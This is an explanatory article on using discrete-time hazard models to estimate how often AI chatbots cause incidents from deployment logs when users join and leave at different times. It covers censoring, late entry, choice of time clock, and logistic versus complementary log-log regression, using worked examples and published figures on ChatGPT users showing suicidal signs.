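# Estimating incident rates from AI deployment logs when users leave, and using them as safety thresholds

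## Why counting harmed users gives the wrong rate when users leave

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents log the interactions between users and their models. From these logs, a company can estimate how often its product causes harm, and it can set in advance the rate at which it will start a safety review. But users join and leave at different times, so a count of harmed users combines people the company observed for a year with people it observed for an afternoon. Discrete-time hazard models, which come from medical statistics and the social sciences, account for this by estimating the chance of a first incident in each week among the users still under observation.

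### What the published weekly figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates from the company's own traffic that each week about 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. Around 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that, with 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

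Both figures measure signs in users, not harm that the model caused. A person may have been suicidal long before opening ChatGPT, and the model may have answered well. Estimating harm from these figures would require knowing how often the model answered badly in those conversations, which the post does not report. It reports an estimated 65% relative fall in the rate of responses that did not fully comply with OpenAI's standard for self-harm and suicide, and a score of 91% compliance on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Multiplying 0.15% by the remaining 9% would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

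OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share than the 0.15%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no prevalence. In May, the company launched a feature that can alert a friend or relative of a user in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such serious situations as rare but gives no rate. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a study of people with mental health concerns who turn to chatbots, still cited the 0.15% in November 2026. OpenAI had cautioned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable, partly because events this rare are hard to detect reliably.

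An incident rate also depends on what is counted in the denominator. The same OpenAI post reports, using a looser definition, that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, counted conversations and found that about 1 in 1,300, or roughly 0.08%, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, according to The Decoder. That figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, because OpenAI's is a share of people in a week, and one person may have dozens of conversations in that time.

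### From a weekly share to a yearly risk

OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly prevalence, meaning the share of users active in a week who show a given sign that week, whether or not it is their first time. This number alone doesn't give a user's risk over a year.

Suppose the published 0.15% holds every week for people who use ChatGPT in all 52 weeks of a year. If the same people show the signs each time, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If each week's cases are instead an independent draw from the whole group, a person gets through one week without signs with probability 0.9985, and through the year with probability 0.9985⁵², or about 0.925. The yearly share is then about 7.5%. The published figure is compatible with both yearly shares, which differ by a factor of 50. For the psychosis and mania figure, the same two assumptions give 0.07% and about 3.6%.

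The two answers differ in how often they assume the signs recur in the same person. Over a year, every 100 such users have a total of 52 × 0.15 = 7.8 weeks with signs. If the people who show any signs do so in *k* different weeks on average, the yearly share is 7.8% divided by *k*. The share is highest, at 7.8%, when *k* = 1, meaning that nobody shows signs in more than one week. Independent draws imply a *k* of about 1.04. If affected users show signs in four weeks of the year, the share is just under 2%, and if they do so in all 52, it is 0.15%. Suicidal crises tend to come and go, so the true share is probably well inside this range, but OpenAI's post gives no value for *k*.

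Most users are not active every week, so weekly prevalence also gives more weight to frequent users. Someone who uses ChatGPT in 50 weeks of the year is counted in 50 weekly denominators, while someone who tries it once is counted in one. Weekly prevalence therefore describes a typical week on the product better than it describes a typical person who signs up.

### Incident, exposure and risk

An *incident* is an event in a user's dealings with the product that meets a written definition of harm or unsafe model behaviour. The definition has to be written down because small changes in wording change the count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template with four slots: who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. In its worked example, the subjects are conversations in which US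 users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is that the AI system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. OpenAI's 0.15% does not measure this kind of system behaviour.

*Exposure* is the opportunity for an incident to happen. It is usually measured in user-weeks, each of which is one user observed for one week. This unit is coarse because some users spend much more time than others in a week. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026) reports that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, or less than an hour and three quarters a week, while under 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. One long session can therefore involve more exposure than another user's whole week, but each user still counts as one user-week.

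Suppose a user, Dana, opens an account at the start of week 1 and uses a chatbot for three weeks without trouble. In week 4 the chatbot encourages her to harm herself, which meets the definition of an incident. Dana has contributed four user-weeks of exposure, one for each week she was in the *at-risk set*. This set consists of the users who, at the start of a week, are still under observation and have not yet had an incident. From week 5 Dana is no longer in the set, even if she keeps using the product, because she has already had an incident.

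If Dana instead stops using the chatbot after week 3 and never returns, she contributes three user-weeks, all without an incident. Statisticians call her record *censored*, meaning that observation ended before any incident appeared, because either the user left or the study stopped. The company knows only that Dana's first incident, if she was ever going to have one, would have come after week 3. Counting her as a user who was never harmed would treat three weeks without an incident as a whole year without one, and deleting her record would discard those three weeks of data.

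The *hazard* for a given week is the probability that a user in the at-risk set has a first incident in that week. If *T* stands for the week of a user's first incident, the hazard in week *t* is

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*).

The *cumulative risk* is the probability that a user has had at least one incident by the end of a stated number of weeks. A user avoids an incident for *t* weeks only by avoiding it in every one of them, so

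cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

The 7.5% above comes from setting every weekly hazard in this formula to 0.15%, which is a prevalence. Using a prevalence as a hazard is safe only where recurrences are rare, because a prevalence includes recurrences while a hazard counts only first events.

### Two tempting denominators

People outside the companies seldom know the exposure at all. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of reported incidents depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. They searched a public database of AI incidents for cases matching their self-harm question and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries stood for large numbers of people, so the assessed number of harms rose from two to between about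 10,000 and 110,000. Neither increase measures a change in risk per conversation.

A company with its own log can count exposure directly, but it still has to choose what to divide by. It could use everyone who signed up or everyone who stayed, and an artificial example shows what happens with each. Suppose 10,000 people sign up on the same day and each faces a hazard of 1% a week. Half of them stop after week 2, for reasons unconnected with any incident. The other half would continue through week 10 if nothing went wrong. The true ten-week risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. On average, the log will show about 100 first incidents among the early leavers and 478 among the rest, for a total of 578.

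| What the company divides | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All first incidents by everyone who signed up | 578 ÷ 10,000 | 5.8% |
| All first incidents by the long-staying half | 578 ÷ 5,000 | 11.6% |
| First incidents by user-weeks at risk | 578 ÷ 57,759 | 1.0% a week, or 9.6% over ten weeks |

Dividing by everyone who signed up gives a figure that is too low by about 40%, because it counts early leavers as unharmed for eight weeks in which nobody observed them. The error grows as people leave sooner. A version of the product that users quit within days will look safer on this measure than one they keep using, even if the two are equally dangerous in any given week. Rapid growth also lowers the figure, because new accounts enlarge the denominator immediately but their incidents happen later.

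Dividing by only the users who stayed overestimates the risk here, because the numerator still includes incidents among users who left. Counting only incidents among users still present in week 10 would correct this in the example, provided that incidents do not themselves cause users to leave. But suppose half of the 478 long-staying users who have an incident quit because of it before the end. The company then finds 239 affected users among the 4,761 who remain, a rate of 5.0%, about half the true risk. The estimate would be even lower if more of the affected users quit.

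The third row of the table is unaffected by that change. A user who quits after a first incident has already been counted in the numerator and has already left the at-risk set, so the departure alters nothing. The calculation does assume that users who leave *before* any incident would have faced the same hazard as those who stayed. This is true by construction in the example but may be false in a real deployment, in which case dividing by user-weeks does not correct the estimate.

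### Where the method comes from

Life tables use the same reasoning. For each year of age, a life table records the share of people alive at the start of the year who die before it ends, which is the hazard at that age. John Graunt drew up an early version from London's death records in 1662, and Edmond Halley published a fuller one for Breslau in 1693.

Medical researchers later faced Dana's problem because some patients dropped out of studies or were still alive when the studies closed. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier (1958) gave the standard solution in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. For each time at which a death occurs, their method calculates the share of patients still under observation who survive past it, then multiplies those shares together. David Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, showed how to relate the hazard to a patient's characteristics,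 such as age or treatment, without specifying how the underlying hazard changes over time.

Both works mainly treat time as continuous, but many records come in whole weeks, terms or years. Paul Allison (1982) showed in *Discrete-Time Methods for the Analysis of Event Histories* that researchers can analyze such data by splitting each person's history into one row per period and fitting the model with ordinary logistic regression. Judith Singer and John Willett (1993), in *It's About Time*, brought the approach to education research to study when students drop out or teachers quit. A deployment log can be arranged the same way, with one row for each user in each week.

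### Two questions about any such rate

A weekly hazard calculated this way can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, because the log may miss incidents or the users who left may have been the ones in most danger. Whether the rate is good enough to act on depends on the decision as much as on the data. For people active all year, OpenAI's weekly figure implies that anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8% show suicidal signs over the year. If the weekly figure is accurate, a company that had chosen to start a review at 10% would know it had not reached that limit, but a company that had chosen 1% could not tell whether it had.

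## Turning a deployment log into a table of users and weeks

A deployment log is a list of messages, each with a time and usually an identifier for the account or device that sent it. Turning that list into a table with one row per user per week at risk involves several decisions, most of which can change the estimated incident rate.

The table below shows the finished rows for three invented users. Dana, as before, opens an account in week 1 and has an incident in week 4. Omar joins in week 2, sends nothing in week 3, returns in week 4, and then stops for good. Priya had already used the product for 20 weeks when logging began, and she is still using it when the analysis ends after week 5. The company replaced model A with model B at the start of week 4.

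| User | Calendar week | Week since sign-up | Active week | Messages | Model | First incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | A | 0 |
| Dana | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 | A | 0 |
| Dana | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | A | 0 |
| Dana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 95 | B | 1 |
| Omar | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | A | 0 |
| Omar | 3 | 2 | none | 0 | A | 0 |
| Omar | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B | 0 |
| Priya | 1 | 21 | unknown | 40 | A | 0 |
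| Priya | 2 | 22 | unknown | 38 | A | 0 |
| Priya | 3 | 23 | unknown | 41 | A | 0 |
| Priya | 4 | 24 | unknown | 44 | B | 0 |
| Priya | 5 | 25 | unknown | 39 | B | 0 |

Dana, Omar and Priya together contribute 12 user-weeks and one first incident. Dana's rows end with her incident, Omar's end with his last week of use, and Priya's end only because the analysis ends. The hazard in any week is the number of that week's rows with a one in the last column, divided by the total number of rows for that week.

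### Linking records to a person

The company can give Dana four rows only if it can tell that the same person wrote the messages in all four weeks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, whom Microsoft recognized by account logins and cookies. They repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that identifies users only by a scrambled internet address. After they removed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, about 2.5 million conversations remained from 1.8 million addresses, or fewer than 1.4 per address. Many of those people may have come only once, but people also change devices and networks, and someone with a new address looks like a new user.

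Accounts are better, though they still don't match people exactly. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) expect their count of users to exceed the number of people because some people have several email addresses. OpenAI also counts logged-out users by browser cookie, so a person who clears cookies or switches devices within a week counts twice.

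Splitting one person into several users turns repeat incidents into first incidents. If identifiers last only a week, everyone is a new user every week and the calculated hazard equals the weekly prevalence. Merging several people into one user can turn first incidents into repeats. If a couple shares an account and one partner has an incident, the account leaves the at-risk set and the other partner's later incident is never counted.

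The records also need cleaning. Scout is an AI tool that staff in Duke University's hospitals use to search patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes removing 1,706 of 82,171 records of its use, mostly repeats of the same event. Repeats don't change the week of a first incident, but they inflate message counts. A second extract contained 2,534 users, down from 2,635 in the first. Nearly all of the missing users had started before the system-wide launch, when Duke recorded access least systematically.

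### What privacy rules do to the link

Chatterji and colleagues had each ChatGPT user's daily message count and time of first use, which is close to a user-week table without the incident column. Their data on what people discussed came from separate samples, one with a single message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and another with up to six messages per person. Such samples can show how common a topic is, but they would usually miss the conversation in which a person's first incident occurred.

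The same samples leave out deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but an incident study would lose data from the weeks before each exclusion took effect. If someone closes an account after 40 weeks, the table loses all 40 of that user's rows, including any with an incident. Suppose 1,000 people use a product, 20 of them have an incident, and ten of those 20 then delete their accounts. The remaining log shows ten incidents among 990 people, so the apparent risk falls from 2% to about 1%.

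Temporary chats cause the same problem for individual conversations. If the company deletes these chats soon afterwards, or stores them without an account identifier, it cannot assign an incident in one of them to a user's row, and the user appears to have had no incident that week.

The table doesn't need names, only a code for each user that stays the same from week to week. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analyzed chat histories donated by 36 undergraduates. Each student had an internal code, which let the researchers follow that student across weeks. But they kept no key connecting the codes to the students, so nobody could find out later whether a student had kept using ChatGPT. A company could similarly save a code, a week number, a message count and an incident flag before it deletes the text, if its privacy terms allow it.

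Outside researchers can seldom build the table because private companies hold most of the long-run data on how people use chatbots (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Measurements*). The results a company publishes may also leave out late weeks. Hicke and Tomlinson reported only figures that covered more than 200 users, and a company following that rule could not publish a hazard for late weeks with 200 or fewer users still at risk.

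### Choosing a clock

In the earlier example, 10,000 people signed up on the same day, so the fourth week of the log was everyone's fourth week of use. In the table above, users signed up at different times, so the hazard depends on how weeks are counted. Three users were at risk in calendar week 4, so Dana's incident gives a hazard of 33%. If weeks are counted from sign-up, the hazard is 100%, because Dana is the only user at risk. Omar left after his third week, and Priya was already in her 24th.

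| Clock | Whom the hazard at step 10 describes |
|---|---|
| Calendar week | Everyone still at risk in the tenth week of logging, old users and new |
| Week since sign-up | People in the tenth week after they joined, whatever the date |
| Active week | People in the tenth week in which they used the product |
| Number of messages | People in their tenth block of, say, 100 messages |

Calendar weeks suit a company that wants to know whether its product became more dangerous in March. If it wants to know how much risk a new user accumulates over the first year, and whether that risk comes early or late, counting weeks from each user's sign-up is more suitable.

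Trends over calendar time can run in the opposite direction to trends over each user's history. Between April and September 2024, the average number of messages that users sent per Bing Copilot conversation rose by about half. Yet Hicke and Tomlinson found that among people who used it on 11 to 25 days, the number fell over each person's history. They attributed such population trends mainly to new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. For the same reason, an incident rate could rise by calendar week even if no individual's risk increased.

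Counting only active weeks leaves out the weeks when no incident could have happened. The hazard is then a risk per week of use, and converting it to a yearly risk requires knowing how many weeks a year people use the product.

A message clock puts heavy and light users on the same scale, but it discards elapsed time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who signals distress ten times. Ten signals in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while ten spread over weekly sessions may point to a more serious pattern, even though the number of messages is similar. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used days instead of sessions to measure how long WildChat users stayed, because someone may open several sessions when they first try the service and never return.

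Week since sign-up is probably the best default for a rate meant to describe risk to users over time, with the other clocks kept as columns. It also avoids a small error that calendar weeks introduce at the start, when someone who joins on a Saturday has only two days of exposure in the first week. Weeks counted from sign-up all have seven days.

### Users who were there before logging began

Priya's first row is for her 21st week. This is *late entry*: a user joins the at-risk set some time after her own clock started. She belongs in the at-risk set for weeks 21 to 25 but not for the earlier ones, because the company would not have seen an incident before week 21.

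Giving Priya 20 incident-free rows for the weeks before she entered the log would make the estimated rate much too low. Suppose 1,000 people like her enter the log after 20 unseen weeks, and each then faces a hazard of 1% a week for ten weeks. The log will contain about 96 first incidents in 9,562 user-weeks, or 1% a week. Adding the 20,000 unseen user-weeks to the denominator would cut the estimate to 0.32%.

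Even with a correct entry date, Priya may have had an incident before logging began, so her next one would not be her first. The company can search older records, define the event as the first incident *since logging began*, or leave out established users. Hicke and Tomlinson left them out because their data did not mark anyone's first conversation. They dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months and treated the remaining users as probably new. This leaves fewer users with unrecorded history, but it also removes the longest-standing users, whose risk may differ.

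Established users are also a selected group, because the log contains only those who stayed long enough to appear in it. In its *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than newer users. It warned that its data did not include people who had signed up a year before and since stopped using Claude. A hazard for week 50 has the same limitation, because it describes people who stay for 50 weeks.

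### Recording the incident and the model

An incident belongs in the week when the conversation took place, even if a reviewer finds it a month later. Until the review is complete, the most recent weeks will look safer than they were. On the message clock, counting should stop at the incident, because later messages could not have contributed to it. Some of Dana's 95 messages in week 4 may have come after the incident.

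The table includes a model column because a long follow-up will usually span several models. ChatGPT has run on a series of them, and Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI also makes occasional changes to a model's weights and to the standing instructions it receives with every query. A change that affects risk may therefore not show up in the product name or even the model name, but a dated version number in each row would capture it. If an update comes midway through a user's week, the analyst can split that row in two or record which version handled most of the messages.

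An update can also change how users behave. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4. The users had settled into consistent ways of phrasing requests on the old model, but on the new one their phrasing became about as varied as a typical beginner's. These users chose to switch, so they may already have been inclined to experiment. Still, if beginners' habits carry a different risk, the hazard after an update will reflect both the new model's behaviour and the users' renewed exploration. A column for weeks since the last update lets an analyst check for this without resetting any user's week count.

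### Deciding that a user has left

People rarely announce that they have stopped using a chatbot, so analysts infer it from inactivity. The period of inactivity they require varies widely. Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, studied newcomers to Reddit's largest conspiracy forum in 2019 and counted them as gone if they posted nothing in the last 30 days of the year. Abedi Firouzjaei (2022), in *Survival analysis for user disengagement prediction*, required more than 24 months without a visit to a question-and-answer site, and also tried 36 months. Leaving is the event of interest in both studies and a form of censoring in an incident study, but in either case the analyst has to decide how much inactivity counts as leaving.

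The Reddit researchers repeated their analysis with 15 and 60 days in place of 30. The 15-day rule gave essentially the same results, but one finding disappeared under the 60-day rule. With the 30-day rule, among people who had joined between the financier Jeffrey Epstein's arrest and his death, those whose first post was about Epstein stayed longer than the others. With the 60-day rule, the two groups' curves overlapped, though both groups still stayed longer than the people who joined after his death.

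The date recorded for a user's departure affects an incident rate more than the length of inactivity required to count the user as gone. Suppose 100 people contribute 1,000 user-weeks before they stop using a product, and ten of them have a first incident during that time. The rate is 1% a week. If the company keeps adding rows for the other 90 until they have been inactive for four weeks, it adds 360 empty weeks and the rate drops to 0.74%. With a 24-month rule, it would drop to about 0.1%. Recording the departure in the last week of use, as in Omar's rows, removes this error.

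Gaps in the middle of a record are harder to handle. Omar's silent week 3 has a row because he came back, and that row lowers the rate slightly, from one incident in 11 user-weeks to one in 12. The row should stay if the rate is meant to describe everyone with a live account, but not if it is meant to describe only people who are using the product. On the active-week clock there are no silent rows, so the incident rate doesn't depend on an inactivity rule.

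Some people return after a long absence. Under the Reddit rule, only the end of the record matters, so a newcomer who vanished for two months and then posted in late December counts as present throughout. *Loss to Follow-Up from HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Care*, a study of men taking preventive HIV drugs in West Africa, counts a man as having left at his last visit before his first absence of more than six months, even if he later resumes care. Applied to a chatbot, this convention gives a clean table but omits any incident after the user returns. A third option is to treat the return as another late entry and put the user back in the at-risk set, provided the company can still recognize the account.

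Companies can use their own data to choose how long a user must be silent before counting as having left. *Loss to Follow-Up as a Competing Risk in an Observational Study* tested several cut-offs on women at risk of HIV in Mombasa, compared each with who returned to the clinic the next year, and chose 90 days because it produced the fewest errors. A company could test a four-week cut-off the same way, by taking everyone who had been silent for four weeks on some past date and counting how many returned.

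The analysis has to stop before the log ends under any rule, because we can't yet know whether a user who went silent last Tuesday will stay silent for four weeks. *Correcting for Mortality Among Patients Lost to Follow Up on Antiretroviral Therapy*, a South African study with a six-month rule, counted patients' time only to mid-2007 and used the rest of that year's records to decide who had left. A four-week rule for the table of Dana, Omar and Priya would require a log that runs to the end of week 9.

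The study of 36 students had no records from after the students donated their histories, in one of two rounds that opened in October 2023 and January 2024. Ammari and colleagues had to treat the donation as the moment of leaving, so a student who used ChatGPT that same morning counts as having abandoned it. Their model records 36 departures and no censoring, and they warn that it describes the donated records and does not forecast what happened afterward. Treating each student as still active on the donation date, unless a long silence came before it, would have been more accurate. Even then, a 30-day rule would have wrongly counted some students as gone over the summer, when use thinned out before picking up again with term.

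Recording a user as having left when the data ended would not change the estimated hazard in an incident study, because she stops contributing rows in either case. The mistake matters when the company compares users who leave with users who stay, because it would count some users as leavers who had not left.

### How fast the at-risk set shrinks

Duke's Scout gives an idea of how quickly users leave. Of the users whom Yeh and colleagues could follow for long enough, 59.8% were active in the first month after the month they started, 47.5% in the third and 45.9% in the sixth. If 10,000 people joined a product and stayed at those rates, about 6,000 would be active in month 1 and 4,600 in month 6. At a hazard of 0.1% a week, the company could expect ten first incidents in the first week but fewer than five in a week six months later, so the later estimate of the hazard would be less certain.

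The first percentage is based on 753 users and the last on only the 342 who had joined early enough, so part of the levelling-off may come from the change of group. Users also did not have to be active in the months between, so someone who started using Scout in October and did not return until April counts as retained in month 6. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, counts returning users in the same way. It found high turnover overall, but retention among some groups of DeepSeek users rose after an initial fall, whereas an at-risk set that nobody can re-enter can only shrink.

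Retention also varied by starting month, with between 40% and 81% of each month's new Scout users active in the following month. Those figures exclude the largest group, the 1,722 people who started in July 2026, when Duke opened Scout to thousands of staff. The data ended on August 6, too early to tell how many of them stayed.

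## Estimating the weekly hazard from the table

A regression with a yes-or-no outcome, fitted to the user-week table, gives the same hazard as dividing each week's first incidents by the number of users at risk. It also lets a company compare the hazard across models, kinds of user and amounts of use.

### A cohort of 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 people start using a chatbot. Over the next four weeks, 130 of them have a first incident, and another 60,000 leave without one.

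| Week since sign-up | At risk | First incidents | Leave after the week | Hazard per 100,000 | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 50 | 30,000 | 50.0 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 69,950 | 35 | 20,000 | 50.0 | 0.10% |
| 3 | 49,915 | 25 | 10,000 | 50.1 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 39,890 | 20 | – | 50.1 | 0.20% |

Each week's at-risk set is the previous week's set minus the previous week's incidents and departures, so week 2 starts with 100,000 − 50 − 30,000 = 69,950 users. Weekly incidents fall by more than half over the four weeks, but the hazard *h*(*t*) stays at about 50 per 100,000.

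Let *S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*) be the probability that a user has no incident in the first *t* weeks, where *T* is the week of the user's first incident. It is the product of 1 − *h* for weeks 1 to *t*, and the cumulative risk, 1 − *S*(*t*), is 0.20% after four weeks. Sources differ on whether the product includes week *t*. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) includes it, as here, while Rodríguez's *Discrete Time Models* defines *S*(*t*) as P(*T* ≥ *t*) and stops a week earlier. An analyst who takes the formula from one and the code from the other could report a four-week risk of 0.15% instead of 0.20%.

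Dividing the 130 incidents by the 100,000 sign-ups gives 0.13%, which understates the risk of four weeks of use by about a third.

### From one user's record to a regression

To fit a hazard model, an analyst writes down the probability of the observed records as a function of the unknown hazards, then finds the hazards that make this probability largest. Statisticians call the function the *likelihood*. Dana, who got through three weeks and had an incident in the fourth, contributes

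(1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × (1 − *h*(3)) × *h*(4).

Omar left after three weeks without an incident, so he contributes only the first three factors. Priya entered the log in her 21st week. When someone enters late, we have to divide their contribution by the probability of having lasted until then, as the textbook chapter *Survival Models* explains. Priya's contribution is therefore *S*(25) ÷ *S*(20). The factors for her first 20 weeks cancel, leaving (1 − *h*(21)) × … × (1 − *h*(25)), one factor for each of her five rows.

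Every user's contribution therefore has one factor per row. Let *y* be the 1 or 0 in the last column of a row. The likelihood for the whole table is

*L* = the product, over all rows, of *h*^*y* × (1 − *h*)^(1 − *y*).

Because of the exponents, each row with an incident contributes a factor of *h* to the likelihood, and every other row contributes 1 − *h*. This is the same likelihood as for one coin toss per row, where each row's coin has its own probability *h* of landing heads. Regression for yes-or-no outcomes maximizes this function, so standard software can fit a hazard model without a special feature for censoring.

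If the model has a separate hazard *h* for each week and no other columns, a week with *n* rows and *d* incidents contributes *h*^*d* × (1 − *h*)^(*n* − *d*) to the likelihood. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives *d*/*h* = (*n* − *d*)/(1 − *h*), so *h* = *d*/*n*. For week 2 of the cohort, the regression returns 35 ÷ 69,950, the fraction in the table.

Suresh and colleagues and Rodríguez both point out that this method can use Dana's four rows without treating them as four different people. The hazard in week 4 is already conditional on Dana's having had no incident in weeks 1 to 3, and multiplying conditional probabilities in sequence is valid whether or not the weeks are independent. The regression's usual standard errors are also valid, provided the event can happen only once. Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Estimating equations for causal survival analysis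 with pooled logistic regression*, contrary to some earlier claims. Allison relied on the same fact in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* to study the promotion of 301 male biochemists, using 1,741 yearly rows without correcting for repeated rows.

The table can become very large. In Zivich and colleagues' example, 1,164 women with HIV were followed for up to 3,653 days, which makes as many as 4.25 million daily rows. Their computer ran out of memory fitting the standard model with a separate term for each day. For a chatbot log, the easiest remedy, which Rodríguez describes, is to merge all rows with the same predictor values and keep only the number of rows and the number of incidents. The cohort's 259,755 user-weeks then shrink to four lines. Distinguishing two chatbot models and three bands of use would make at most 24 lines.

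### What must be true of the users who leave

The likelihood above has no factors for the probability that a user leaves. Let *C* be the last week in which a user is under observation, and let *x* stand for the recorded facts about the user. For someone who left, *T* is the week in which the first incident would have come if that person had kept using the product. The analyst can ignore departures if, for every week *t* and every *x*,

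P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*, *C* ≥ *t*, *x*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*, *x*).

Among users with the same recorded facts who would have reached week *t* without an incident, those still under observation that week must have the same hazard as the whole group would have had if nobody had left. When this holds, the factor for every row in the table uses the right hazard, and leaving out the factors for departures does not bias the estimate.

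*Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* states the condition in this form and notes that it is slightly weaker than requiring *T* and *C* to be independent. Whether the condition holds also depends on what the table records. Heavy users may both stay longer and have more incidents. This does not bias the estimate if the model includes amount of use and if, among people who use the product equally, those who leave have the same risk of an incident as those who stay.

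The condition can fail even for users whose records stop only because the study ended. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) gives the example of a disease whose treatment improves during a study, so that the patients who join last have both the best outlook and the shortest records. Suppose a company replaces model A with a safer model B near the end of its log. Recent users who have not yet reached their fifth week will all use B that week, but many of the fifth weeks already in the log were on A. The estimated hazard for week 5 is then too high for the group as a whole. Including the model column solves this.

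The table alone can't show whether censoring is independent. *On the assumption of independent right censoring* (2019) proves that any pattern of observed events and departures could have come from a process with independent censoring. If the users who left were in more danger than the recorded facts suggest, the estimated hazard will be too low, and the error won't be visible in the fitted model.

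### Users who leave in the middle of a week

In the cohort table, everyone leaves at the end of a week. Suppose instead that the 30,000 people who leave in week 1 do so evenly through the week, each using the product for half of it on average. If the hazard for a full week of use is 50 per 100,000, the log will show only about 42.5 first incidents on average: 35 among the 70,000 who stay and 7.5 among the 30,000 before they would have left. The estimate then depends on which leavers have a row for that week.

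| Users who leave during the week without an incident | Rows | Estimated hazard per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All get a row | 100,000 | 42.5 |
| Only those who stayed for at least half the week get a row | 85,000 | 50.0 |
| None gets a row | 70,000 | 60.7 |

Suresh and colleagues describe all three rules and warn that the first, which Omar's rows use, can bias the hazard downward when many people leave. Rodríguez prescribes the third because nobody knows whether a person who left on Wednesday would have got through the week without an incident. In this example the third rule overestimates the hazard, because the 7.5 incidents among people who were about to leave stay in the numerator, but most of those people are removed from the denominator.

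The middle rule works here because people leave evenly through the week. Real users may leave less evenly, since many probably try a chatbot once and never return, which would put most first-week departures on the first day. Daily rows for the first week or two would reduce the error. But a last message on Tuesday doesn't always mean that exposure ended on Tuesday, because that one day is a full week's use for someone who opens the chatbot only on Tuesdays.

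### Logistic and complementary log-log models

A hazard has to lie between 0 and 1, so the regression works on a transformed scale. The logistic form is

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *α*(*t*) + *βx*,

where *α*(*t*) sets the baseline for week *t* and *β* is the effect of a column *x*. Raising *e* to the power *β* gives an odds ratio. The complementary log-log form is

log(−log(1 − *h*)) = *α*(*t*) + *βx*,

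and here *e* to the power *β* is a hazard ratio.

The second form follows from assuming that one user faces *r* times the risk of another at every moment of the week. If *r* is 2, the first user's chance of getting through one week without an incident equals the other user's chance of getting through two such weeks, so 1 − *h* = (1 − *h*₀)², where *h*₀ is the other user's hazard. For any *r*, 1 − *h* = (1 − *h*₀)^*r*. Taking logarithms twice gives the equation above, with *β* = log *r*.

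The next table shows what happens to three baseline hazards when *e* to the power *β* is 2.

| Baseline weekly hazard | Logistic | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.09995% | 0.099975% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 51.0% |

At the cohort's hazard, the two forms differ by one incident in four million user-weeks. Zivich and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that odds ratios approximate hazard ratios when the event's risk is below 10% in every interval, and the risk of a serious incident should be far below that. The choice of form matters for common outcomes, such as loosely defined incidents or leaving, since 30% of the cohort left after the first week.

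If the hazard ratio is constant over time, *r* in the complementary log-log form stays the same whether the rows are days, weeks or months, so two teams that divide time differently can compare coefficients. The health research papers *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) and *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) both use this form. Rodríguez says most analysts nonetheless choose the logistic form, probably because they know it better.

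### Week effects

The choices for *α*(*t*) range from one value for all weeks, which makes the hazard constant, to a separate value for each week, which is the most flexible. Zivich and colleagues compared five choices in simulations with 250 to 2,000 people, in which the true hazard changed over time. They used each choice to estimate how much a treatment changed the risk by time 15 and by time 30. The constant version gave biased estimates at both times, and a straight line gave a noticeably biased one at time 15. Separate values for each period gave estimates with almost no bias but somewhat larger random error.

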